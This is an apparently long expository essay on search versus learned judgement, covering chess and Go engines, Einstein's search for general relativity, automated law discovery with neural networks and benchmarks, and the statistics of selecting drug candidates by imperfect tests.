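DeepMind tested the trained AlphaZero in a hundred games against Stockfish 8, a version of the open-source engine that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. Each program had a minute per move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

The match compared two complete systems, so we cannot tell from it how much of the margin came from the search method. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed, while AlphaZero had four chips built for neural networks. But Stockfish lost despite examining nearly 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero, most likely because of the quality of AlphaZero's estimates.

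Stockfish 8 scored a position by adding up hand-chosen features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a tuned weight. It searched with alpha–beta and used riskier shortcuts. One relied on the assumption that passing would be worse than the best available move. This assumption fails in zugzwang, so Stockfish switched the shortcut off where simple tests suggested zugzwang was likely.

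Stockfish has changed since then. In 2020 its developers introduced a small, fast neural network for evaluating positions, in an announcement listed in *ChessQA* (2025). Modern versions use such a network inside the traditional alpha–beta search, according to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025). Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, still uses AlphaZero's design. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the two programs' ratings on 19 April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a gap of 208 points means that Stockfish should score about 77 per cent against Leela.

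The strongest engines adopted learned estimates, but they did not all adopt AlphaZero's search. Silver and colleagues had suggested that this search suited learned estimates better than alpha–beta did. They argued that a neural network sometimes makes large errors, and that alpha–beta passes the largest of them up to the current position, whereas AlphaZero's search averages many estimates, so the errors tend to cancel. They may be right, but Stockfish's results since then show that an engine can still play extremely well using learned estimates with alpha–beta.

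In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess using estimates alone, with no tree search. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength, in blitz games against people on Lichess. But *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the same program was rated only 2299 in a tournament of engines, and calls such programs masters rather than grandmasters. Ratings depend on the opponents, so neither figure is the single correct one.

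The latest networks of this kind also rely partly on search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* starts from Chessformer, a network that learned to reproduce the visit counts of AlphaZero-style searches. Those searches took place before the game, and the network stores their results in compressed form.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Around 1980 the computer scientists Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found that in some games a program would play worse if it looked further ahead.

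In a simple model of a game, every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The values of the two positions that a player can move to are independent. A position is lost exactly when both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, so the share w of won positions satisfies w = 1 − w², which gives w ≈ 0.62.

Now suppose that a program's estimates are wrong for 5 per cent of positions, and that the errors are independent. The program looks one move ahead, estimates both positions it could reach, and uses those estimates to judge the current position. If the current position is lost, the program gets it right only if both estimates are right, so the error rate nearly doubles, to 9.75 per cent. If it is won and only one move wins, the program usually misses the win if it misjudges that move. But if both moves win, the program goes wrong only when both estimates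 are wrong, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time.

Whether errors grow therefore depends on the share s of won positions that have two winning moves. Looking two moves further ahead multiplies small error rates by about 2(1 − s), so they shrink if s is above one half and grow if it is below. With unrelated values, s is only 0.24.

| Moves looked ahead | Wrong verdicts, unrelated values (s = 0.24) | Wrong verdicts, similar values (s = 0.8) |
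|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 26.6% | 0.1% |

When the program looks ten moves ahead in the first game, it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Always answering "won" would be wrong 38 per cent of the time.

Chess and Go are usually more like the second game. A single move changes little on the board, so if one sensible move keeps a large advantage, several others probably do as well. Estimates also tend to improve towards the end of the game, and they become exact when the search reaches checkmate or an endgame table, whereas the example assumed 5 per cent errors at every depth. But some parts of chess, such as Stiller's 262-move win, resemble the first game. Good and bad moves lie side by side there, so small errors in an estimate can lead to a bad move.

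Looking ahead helps in practice. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) gives a position in which Black is in check. When a program looks two half-moves ahead, it moves the king into the corner, and White then advances a pawn that traps a rook. When it looks eight half-moves ahead, it finds the pawn move that prevents this. One position is weak evidence, but *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more systematic test on two chess programs, one using a trained network and the other using heuristic rules. Adding search made both stronger, and the result held across five repeated runs. The network with search still scored almost nothing against Stockfish, so search did not make up for its weak estimates.

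### Move 37 and what Go players learned

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, it surprised both Lee and the commentators by placing a stone further from the edge than convention recommended at that stage. This version of AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but imitation can't explain the move, because AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

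The following year a later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, beat that version 89–11. If Ke Jie was right, players had a lot to learn from these programs. Could they learn it by looking at the moves?

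Human Go players seem to have learned from these programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of human decisions in Go was fairly stable until a strong program became freely available in early 2017. It then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

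Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment in the Korean army, where Go players had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is better evidence that the programs were responsible than the rise after 2017 alone, which could have had other causes.

It is harder to tell whether players understood new principles or memorised good openings. A separate 2023 study by Shin and colleagues compared human decisions before and after these programs arrived. It found more novelty afterwards, and novelty was associated with better decisions. But a move that is new to human play may still be copied from a program, so the finding is compatible with both explanations.

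Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, looked at 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found a smaller effect. He compared the first two moves of each game with those of the preceding period. The distribution of these moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. Young professionals had led a much greater burst of experimentation in the 1930s.

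This conflicts with Shin's results less than it appears to. After allowing for symmetry, players have used only 256 pairs of opening moves, and eight of those account for 90 per cent of games, which leaves little room for novelty. Beheim's measure also tracks change from one period to the next, so its return to normal doesn't mean players went back to their old openings. But he found a similar pattern for moves three to five, and when he mapped the first 50 moves he found no new clusters of openings after AlphaGo. In the opening, at least, the programs mostly led players to adjust what they were already doing.

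### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its network's internal activity. The researchers also found that many of these concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

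Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for a direction in the space of these numbers that used as few of them as possible and along which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the others. Each direction was a candidate concept, and the positions that fitted it became puzzles.

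Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To find out which could be taught, the team took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on the puzzles for a concept, trained it on some of these puzzles and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because their directions were no easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

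Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, took part. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without names or explanations for the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
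| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 later. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle suggests what grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is better because the pawn's move has left Black's king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square. A strong player can follow this explanation and check it at the board. Nobody has managed to give a similar explanation for the slow middle part of the two-bishop ending.

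The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles in the middle phase, which would have helped to separate these effects from learning a particular concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could also score by picking up its style. I think the grandmasters probably learned something, though it might have been a general willingness to consider odd moves.

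The concepts had also passed a test of teachability before any person saw them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn, since some concepts that failed the test may matter for its play but be hard to teach. There are also few examples from outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes game-playing as a rare case in which machine-discovered strategies have shaped how people solve problems.

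### Positions that strong programs misjudge

Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), found that KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, lost games because it badly misjudged certain unusual positions that amateurs could judge correctly. More searching made these errors less common but did not eliminate them.

Training the programs on such positions largely worked for the positions already known, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) found that the retrained programs still failed on others. Switching to a different type of neural network did not solve the problem either.

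A program that learns from its own games has little experience of positions it rarely reaches, so some weak spots are to be expected. Surprisingly, search doesn't correct them. Averaging cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low, and here every estimate comes from the same network. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the error carries over to every line of play that leads to one of them. Simon's searcher had the same problem with a dial that always clicked at the same wrong setting. In Go, the final score eventually reveals the mistake.

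## Theories of gravity: finding a law with little data

Observations can contradict a proposed law of gravity but never fully confirm it, because they can't cover every case to which it applies. Albert Einstein had very little data when he began looking for a law to replace Newton's in 1907. He knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, and that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's predictions. By the end of 1915 he had the general theory of relativity, which physicists still use. Many of his private calculations survive, so historians can see which candidates he tried and dropped.

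### Four requirements

In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. Einstein's first step toward resolving this was the equivalence principle. Because all bodies fall at the same rate, someone in a small closed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein therefore treated gravity and acceleration as two descriptions of the same thing.

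By August 1912, when he moved to Zurich, he had concluded that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Ten numbers at each point, together called the metric, give the interval between neighbouring events. He needed field equations to describe how matter determines the metric. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, lists the main requirements he set for them:

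- For weak gravity and slow bodies, the theory must agree with Newton's (the Newtonian limit).
- Energy and momentum must be conserved.
- The equivalence principle must hold.
- The equations must keep the same form in every coordinate system, including rotating and accelerating ones (general covariance).

These requirements let Einstein evaluate partial steps. He could write down a candidate equation and check on paper whether it met a requirement, without waiting for astronomical observations. The requirements are also more selective than they look. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that if the equations contain at most second derivatives of the metric, as Newton's theory would suggest, then general covariance and conservation leave a single family of equations with two adjustable constants. The Newtonian limit fixes one constant, and the other is too small to matter in the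 solar system. Einstein did not have this theorem, and he misapplied one of his requirements.

### Nearly right in 1912

A notebook from Zurich, which the historian of science John Norton describes page by page, records what Einstein did next. At first Einstein used rather elementary methods. Then the Riemann tensor, a mathematical object that describes curvature, appears beside the name of his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who had found it in the work of others. From it Einstein formed the Ricci tensor, which has ten components, as many as the table of energy, momentum and stress that describes matter. The obvious candidate for the law was that the two are proportional.

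In weak gravity, three of the Ricci tensor's four main terms have no counterpart in Newton's theory, and Einstein wrote next to them that they "should vanish". After some laborious calculation, he found coordinates, now called harmonic, in which they do vanish, and he noted that the result was certain.

Then he checked the conservation of energy. Let h_μν be the small difference between the metric and that of flat spacetime, η_μν, and let h be its trace, a sum of its diagonal components with the appropriate signs. The candidate then becomes

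□h_μν = −2κT_μν,

where T_μν describes matter, κ is a constant and □ is a combination of second derivatives. Conservation requires ∂^μT_μν = 0, so □(∂^μh_μν) = 0. In harmonic coordinates ∂^μh_μν = ½∂_νh. Together these imply that □h is the same everywhere. But the trace of the candidate equation is □h = −2κT, so T must be the same everywhere too. For ordinary matter T is the density, up to a sign, so the equation would not even allow a star surrounded by empty space.

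Einstein repaired this with one extra term:

□(h_μν − ½η_μνh) = −2κT_μν.

Harmonic coordinates now guarantee conservation, because they make the divergence of the equation's left-hand side zero. As Straumann points out, the equation is exactly the final theory's equation for weak gravity, which Einstein had written down three years before the final theory.

Einstein gave up the equation, in Straumann's view largely because it makes space slightly curved around a star. His earlier work had wrongly convinced him that in a weak, unchanging field only one of the ten components of the metric would vary, the one that governs the rate of clocks. But a slow planet's path through spacetime runs almost entirely in the time direction, so a slight curvature of space barely affects it, and the equation still agrees with Newton. Einstein was right to require that agreement, but his test for it was too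 strict and excluded the correct equation, just as some of DENDRAL's rules had excluded correct molecules.

Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered. In *Untying the Knot*, Janssen and Renn (2004) doubt that Einstein noticed the conflict between harmonic coordinates and flat space. They put more weight on how he used coordinate conditions. A modern physicist imposes such a condition to compare the theory with Newton's and then drops it, but on their account Einstein treated it as a permanent part of the theory. He therefore needed a single condition that gave the Newtonian limit and energy conservation and also allowed rotating coordinates, and he could not find one. Norton believes that Einstein understood the modern method and had other reasons for his choice.

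Einstein made two more attempts based on the Riemann tensor and dropped both. One used an expression historians call the November tensor, because he returned to it in November 1915.

### Eighteen seconds of arc

In the spring of 1913 Einstein changed his approach and built new equations directly from the Newtonian limit and the conservation laws, by analogy with electromagnetism. He published them with Grossmann in a paper known by the first word of its German title, *Entwurf* ("outline"). He could only guarantee that the equations kept their form under a narrow class of coordinate changes, a limitation he called the theory's "ugly dark spot".

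Mercury's orbit offered a test of theories of gravity. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. Under Newton's law, the pull of the other planets should move it about 530 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree), but astronomers had found that it moved about 45 more, give or take 5. The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 9* cites a letter showing that Einstein was already trying to explain the difference in 1907.

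Einstein calculated his new theory's prediction for Mercury in June 1913 with his friend Michele Besso. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reconstructs the work from the surviving sheets. Einstein got 1,821 seconds of arc per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets combined, and wrote "independently checked" next to it. The two men had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares that mass, the result was a hundred times too large. The correct figure was 18 seconds, less than half of the motion that needed explaining.

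Einstein kept quiet about the 18 seconds and went on with the theory. Janssen and Renn think this was perfectly rational. A prediction of 1,800 seconds would have refuted the theory, but a shortfall of 25 seconds might have had some other cause. Einstein and Besso checked whether the Sun's rotation could explain it, but its effect was much too small and had the wrong sign.

Meanwhile Einstein developed two arguments, both wrong, that the theory's defect was unavoidable. One, the "hole argument", was meant to show that no generally covariant equations could be acceptable. The other, from 1914, was meant to show that only the *Entwurf* equations met his requirements.

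### November 1915

Einstein abandoned the theory in the autumn of 1915. In September he accepted that it could not treat the forces in a rotating system as gravity, a problem Besso had pointed out two years earlier. In October he saw that his argument for the uniqueness of his equations failed, because the conditions meant to single them out held for every candidate in a large class.

Einstein then redefined the gravitational field, replacing simple derivatives of the metric with the Christoffel symbols, each a combination of three such derivatives. Janssen and Renn argue that he obtained the November tensor by putting this new definition into the formalism he had built for the *Entwurf* theory. Most earlier historians thought he had abandoned the physical approach and gone back to the mathematics of the notebook. Janssen and Renn describe their case as strong but largely circumstantial.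 If they are right, his years on a false theory gave him the means to prove conservation of energy for equations he could not make work in 1912.

| Date | Candidate | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Ricci tensor proportional to matter | Same density everywhere |
| 1912 | The same with an extra term, for weak gravity | Curved space, which Einstein mistakenly excluded |
| 1912–13 | November tensor | Could not show that energy was conserved |
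| 1913–15 | *Entwurf* equations | Rotation; also gave 18 seconds for Mercury |
| 4 November 1915 | November tensor again | Unwanted restriction on the metric |
| 25 November 1915 | Final field equations | None that Einstein found |

He presented the Mercury calculation on 18 November. In general relativity, the extra advance of the perihelion in each orbit is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance (half the long axis of its orbit) and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury GM/c² is 1.48 km, a is 57.9 million km and e is 0.206, which gives 0.1035 seconds of arc. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 seconds. The *Entwurf* theory gives 5/12 of this, or 18. Einstein explained to Besso that the effect was larger because the spatial parts of the metric now contributed.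 The curvature of space he had refused to accept in 1912 was therefore what Mercury's orbit required. (His last change to the equations, a week later, affects only places where there is matter, so the calculation still held.)

Einstein knew the answer he was looking for, but the formula has no constant he could have adjusted to reach it. The agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than a fitted curve would be.

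### How much evidence it takes to find a theory

No new observation prompted Einstein to change his equations in 1915. He had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for years. Did he already have enough evidence in 1912, or even earlier, to identify the right theory?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* that Einstein must have had enough evidence for general relativity by the time he formulated it. The essay starts from a well-known story in which a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted the theory. Einstein said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

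The argument measures evidence in bits. A test supplies k bits if a wrong hypothesis has a chance of 1 in 2^k of passing it, while the right one always passes. With 100 million possible hypotheses, a test of 20 bits, or about a million to one, would leave around a hundred wrong ones standing. It takes about 27 bits to leave only one. In general, if there are 2^k equally likely hypotheses and the evidence amounts to e bits, the probability that a surviving hypothesis is correct is roughly

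1 / (1 + 2^(k−e)).

This is 50 per cent when e equals k, 89 per cent with three more bits and 99.9 per cent with ten. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to find the hypothesis, and a little more makes it almost certain. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that Einstein had only just enough evidence to single out general relativity. People also use evidence inefficiently, so Einstein probably had far more than an ideal reasoner would have needed, and his confidence was reasonable.

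The notebook supports the first half of this argument. Einstein used a few general facts to reach the right equation for weak gravity within months of learning the necessary mathematics. Those facts must have excluded almost every other equation, as Lovelock's theorem later confirmed.

The second half is weaker, because Einstein was just as confident about a theory that was wrong. In March 1914 he told his friend Heinrich Zangger that he no longer had "the slightest doubt" about the *Entwurf* theory. That month he also wrote to Besso that he was sure of it whether or not astronomers managed to observe the coming solar eclipse. The Einstein Papers Project records that the astronomer Erwin Freundlich led an expedition to the Crimea to observe the eclipse in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. Einstein's final theory predicts that the Sun bends starlight twice as much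 as he then expected, so good measurements would have contradicted him.

Yudkowsky could reply that his argument applies only to someone who has found the right theory, but Einstein couldn't know in advance whether he had found it. He had enough evidence in 1912 and for three years drew the wrong conclusion from it. The calculation in bits assumes that a reasoner applies each test correctly, but Einstein's errors were in the tests themselves. That made a separate check, such as Besso's or an astronomer's, valuable. Einstein seems to have recognised this more than the story suggests. The editors at the Einstein Papers Project find good evidence that he seemed certain in 1919, but also that he insisted observations could disprove the theory. Hentschel, in *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*, says he could often hardly wait for the results.

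A further objection comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in a comment on *Einstein's Arrogance* that most theorists who believe they have the right theory are wrong, and that Einstein may have been one who got lucky. Luck can replace some of the evidence. Suppose the right theory takes 27 bits of evidence to find and every theorist has 20. Each then has a 1 in 128 chance of guessing correctly among the remaining candidates. If 200 theorists guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is 79 per cent, and people will remember whoever was right.

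But only a handful of physicists were working on relativistic theories of gravity before 1915, so luck of this kind could have supplied perhaps three bits in Einstein's case, and a few more if we count his own repeated attempts, but not 27. The objection is stronger against the idea that Einstein had a reliable method. He spent much of the rest of his life looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, without success. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) calls the heuristics that led to general relativity "uniquely successful". He also seems to have misremembered those heuristics. In later life he credited general relativity to a purely mathematical approach, which he recommended for the unified theory, but in Janssen and Renn's reconstruction he was guided mainly by physical reasoning.

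*Einstein's Speed*, another essay by Yudkowsky, points out that scientists still have to use incomplete evidence to decide which ideas to test, before any decisive experiment. Einstein's record suggests that a theorist can make that choice well even when their reasoning is not nearly reliable enough to replace the test.

### Kepler's law and Newton's law

Einstein's constraints were useful because they came from knowledge about how the world works. A much simpler kind of search looks only for patterns in the data. In the late 1970s Pat Langley wrote BACON, a program that searched tables of numbers for laws, and later developed it with Herbert Simon and others. Its main heuristics were to form the ratio of two quantities that rise together, to form the product if one rises as the other falls, and to announce a law when something stays constant. One demonstration used three imaginary planets:

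| Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

BACON finds Kepler's third law in three steps. Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so it takes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is constant.

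The search was so short because most of the work came before it. Kepler had to decide to compare distance and period, and to calculate the distances from observations made on a moving Earth. With real measurements, the last column also varies slightly, so someone has to decide how much variation to ignore.

Kepler's law summarises the orbits around one star, but it does not predict what happens if the star's mass changes or how planets disturb one another. Newton's law predicts both, so unlike Kepler's it can serve as a world model. Astronomers needed it to discover the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. They had to calculate that the other planets cause 530 arcseconds per century of the orbit's precession before they could notice that another 43 were unexplained.

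### A network that predicts orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position very accurately.

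They then tested what the network had learned with an "inductive bias probe", which gives a trained network a small amount of information about a new but related task and checks how it extrapolates. A network that represents orbits in terms of forces and masses should need only a few examples to learn to predict the force on a planet. The team trained the network further on examples of forces and compared its predictions with the true values. They also used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of numbers, to find the law that best described its predictions.

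The network predicted orbits accurately, but its predicted forces were badly wrong. The best formula was nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another, so the network had not arrived at Newton's law.

The network may still have had a model of orbits, however. A planet orbiting one dominant star follows almost the same ellipse each time, so a network given a long stretch of the path can extend the ellipse without representing any force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the force law failed to emerge. It changed how the network handled positions and made the network more robust to its own errors, after which the network learned to fit ellipses. When the network was also restricted to the most recent positions, representations of force appeared. The restriction built in a correct assumption about physics, because Newton's law needs only the current position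 and velocity, which a few recent positions provide. Fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the path.

### What a competent agent has to know

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to suggest the opposite. The paper proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that we can recover this model from the agent's choices.

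The proof uses the agent's choices between goals to estimate the probabilities in its model. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and that the agent will press it 100 times. We ask the agent to choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the second goal when k is 50 and the first when k is 90. It switches when k is about 70, which shows that it puts the probability at about 70 per cent. We can reconstruct the whole model by repeating this for every action and situation. The bound on the error shrinks as the goals get longer, roughly as the inverse square root of the number of steps.

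The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, the rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also come close to the best possible success rate on all goals up to a certain length. An agent that plans only one step ahead need not have such a model.

This is compatible with Vafa's result. The theorem's world model is a list of probabilities for what follows each action, and it may be as unreadable as AlphaZero's weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee a short law or correct predictions outside the environment where the agent is competent. An agent could steer spacecraft very well around one star without having a formula that a physicist could apply to another star.

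### Testing machines on altered laws

Asking a language model to find Newton's law doesn't test discovery, because the law is in its training data. NewtonBench, a set of tasks by Zheng and colleagues (2026), therefore alters known laws in 12 areas of physics. The model designs experiments, for instance by choosing two masses and a distance and receiving the measured force, and then submits a formula. In the easiest version, it can vary one quantity at a time, much like setting Simon's dials one by one. If doubling the distance divides the force by 2.83, the force is inversely proportional to the distance to the power 1.5. In the harder versions, the altered law is one part of a larger system.

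In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report how often three fairly small models found the right formula. They also tested EpiCompass, an add-on that records each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and any open questions.

| Model | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks | All tasks | All tasks with EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
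| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 86.1% | 3.7% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.7% | 7.4% | 37.7% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4% | 12.5% | 66.5% | 72.1% |

Larger models may do considerably better, so the types of error are more informative than the scores. In 25 per cent of its runs, the first model made claims that its own data did not support, and in 16 per cent it noted that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. Einstein did much the same with Besso's warning about rotation, although keeping a theory despite conflicting evidence is sometimes the right choice. EpiCompass reduced the first error to 20 per cent of runs and the second to 10 per cent, but the share of runs that explored too few ideas fell only from 17 to 15 per cent.

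A second set of tasks, DiscoverPhysics, is closer to Kepler's situation. The program observes noisy paths of particles in a world with unfamiliar physics and must produce a working law and an explanation. The best of the three models, Gemini-3.7-Flash, passed 6 per cent of these tasks on its first attempt, and 15 per cent with EpiCompass.

In both sets of tasks, the designers have already chosen the world and decided what counts as an experiment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more demanding test: train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. Most of the ideas and evidence it would need had been published by then, including the equivalence principle, the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and the mathematics that Grossmann found. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained language models on texts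 from before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913, but they intended the models as a tool for historians.

Such a test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and a later preface or a misdated book could reveal the answer. Scoring is also a problem, because the examiners know the right theory. If the model produces a thousand theories and a physicist picks out general relativity, the physicist has contributed about ten bits of information, which the model would have to supply itself to match Einstein.

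## Drug discovery: choosing molecules by imperfect tests

Einstein could check a candidate law on paper against existing measurements of Mercury's orbit, but a chemist who makes a promising molecule usually has to wait many years for clinical trials to show whether it helps patients. Until then, the chemist relies on proxies, such as how tightly the molecule binds to a protein or whether it helps a sick mouse. Chemists drop the candidates that do badly on these tests, so nobody finds out which of them would have helped patients.

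### How many molecules there are

The usual figure for the number of drug-like molecules is 10^60. According to Drug Discovery News, it comes from a 1996 estimate by Bohacek and colleagues for molecules with up to 30 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur. The University of Jena's *How many small molecules could be out there?* traces it to a figure caption and a long footnote, in which Bohacek and colleagues admitted that the number at each step of their calculation was incorrect and that they only wanted to show that the total was enormous. The Jena article extrapolates from complete counts of very light molecules to about 10^40 for the same range of weights. Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek (2013), in *Estimation of the size of drug-like chemical space based on GDB-17 data*, estimate 10^33 and mention another estimate of 10^23.

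These figures differ by a factor of up to 10^37, but all of them are too large for brute-force search. Even 10^23 molecules would take about three million years to check at a billion a second. The largest collections that chemists can search are far smaller. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of molecules listed for sale at close to 100 billion.

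### Faster screening and fewer drugs per dollar

The tools for searching this space have improved greatly. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and that automated screening has cut the cost of testing them tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet between 1950 and 2010 the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a hundredfold fall over the period. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his co-authors named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for the rapid improvement of computer chips.

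Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, attributes much of the decline to past success. When a good drug's patent expires, the drug becomes cheap, and a new one has to improve on it to be worth selling. Companies therefore move to diseases that nobody can treat well, such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory tests tend to be least reliable. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to drugs that worked in people, and those drugs removed most of the commercial reason for using the models. Poor models can stay in use for decades because they never lead to drugs that would make them redundant.

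The decline stopped around 2010, and annual approvals have roughly doubled since then. Scannell attributes part of the recovery to rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, which researchers can reproduce fairly faithfully in the laboratory. He also notes that each new drug has fewer eligible patients.

Could slightly worse tests really cancel out such large gains in speed? A short calculation suggests that they could.

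### The arithmetic of selection

Give each candidate a true value T, its benefit to patients, and a test score X. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

T = rX + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is a normally distributed error, independent of X and zero on average. If we pick the candidate with the highest X, this tells us nothing about its E. The expected true value of the winner is therefore r times the expected highest score.

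To estimate the highest score, we can use the fact that a normal variable exceeds a large value x with a probability of roughly e^(−x²/2). Among N candidates, about one will score above x when this probability is 1/N, which happens when x is √(2 ln N). So the expected true value of the winner is roughly

r × √(2 ln N).

The result is proportional to the correlation but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. This approximation is slightly too high for practical numbers of candidates, so the table uses exact values for the highest score.

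| Candidates tested | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 million | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

A laboratory that tests a thousand candidates with r = 0.6 can expect its winner's true value to be 0.6 × 3.241, or about 1.945, standard deviations above the average. A laboratory that tests a million with r = 0.4 can expect 0.4 × 4.863, which is also about 1.945. The better test makes up for a thousandfold difference in the number of candidates. The second laboratory can also expect its winner to fall further short of its test score, which is about 4.9, compared with 3.2 for the first laboratory's winner.

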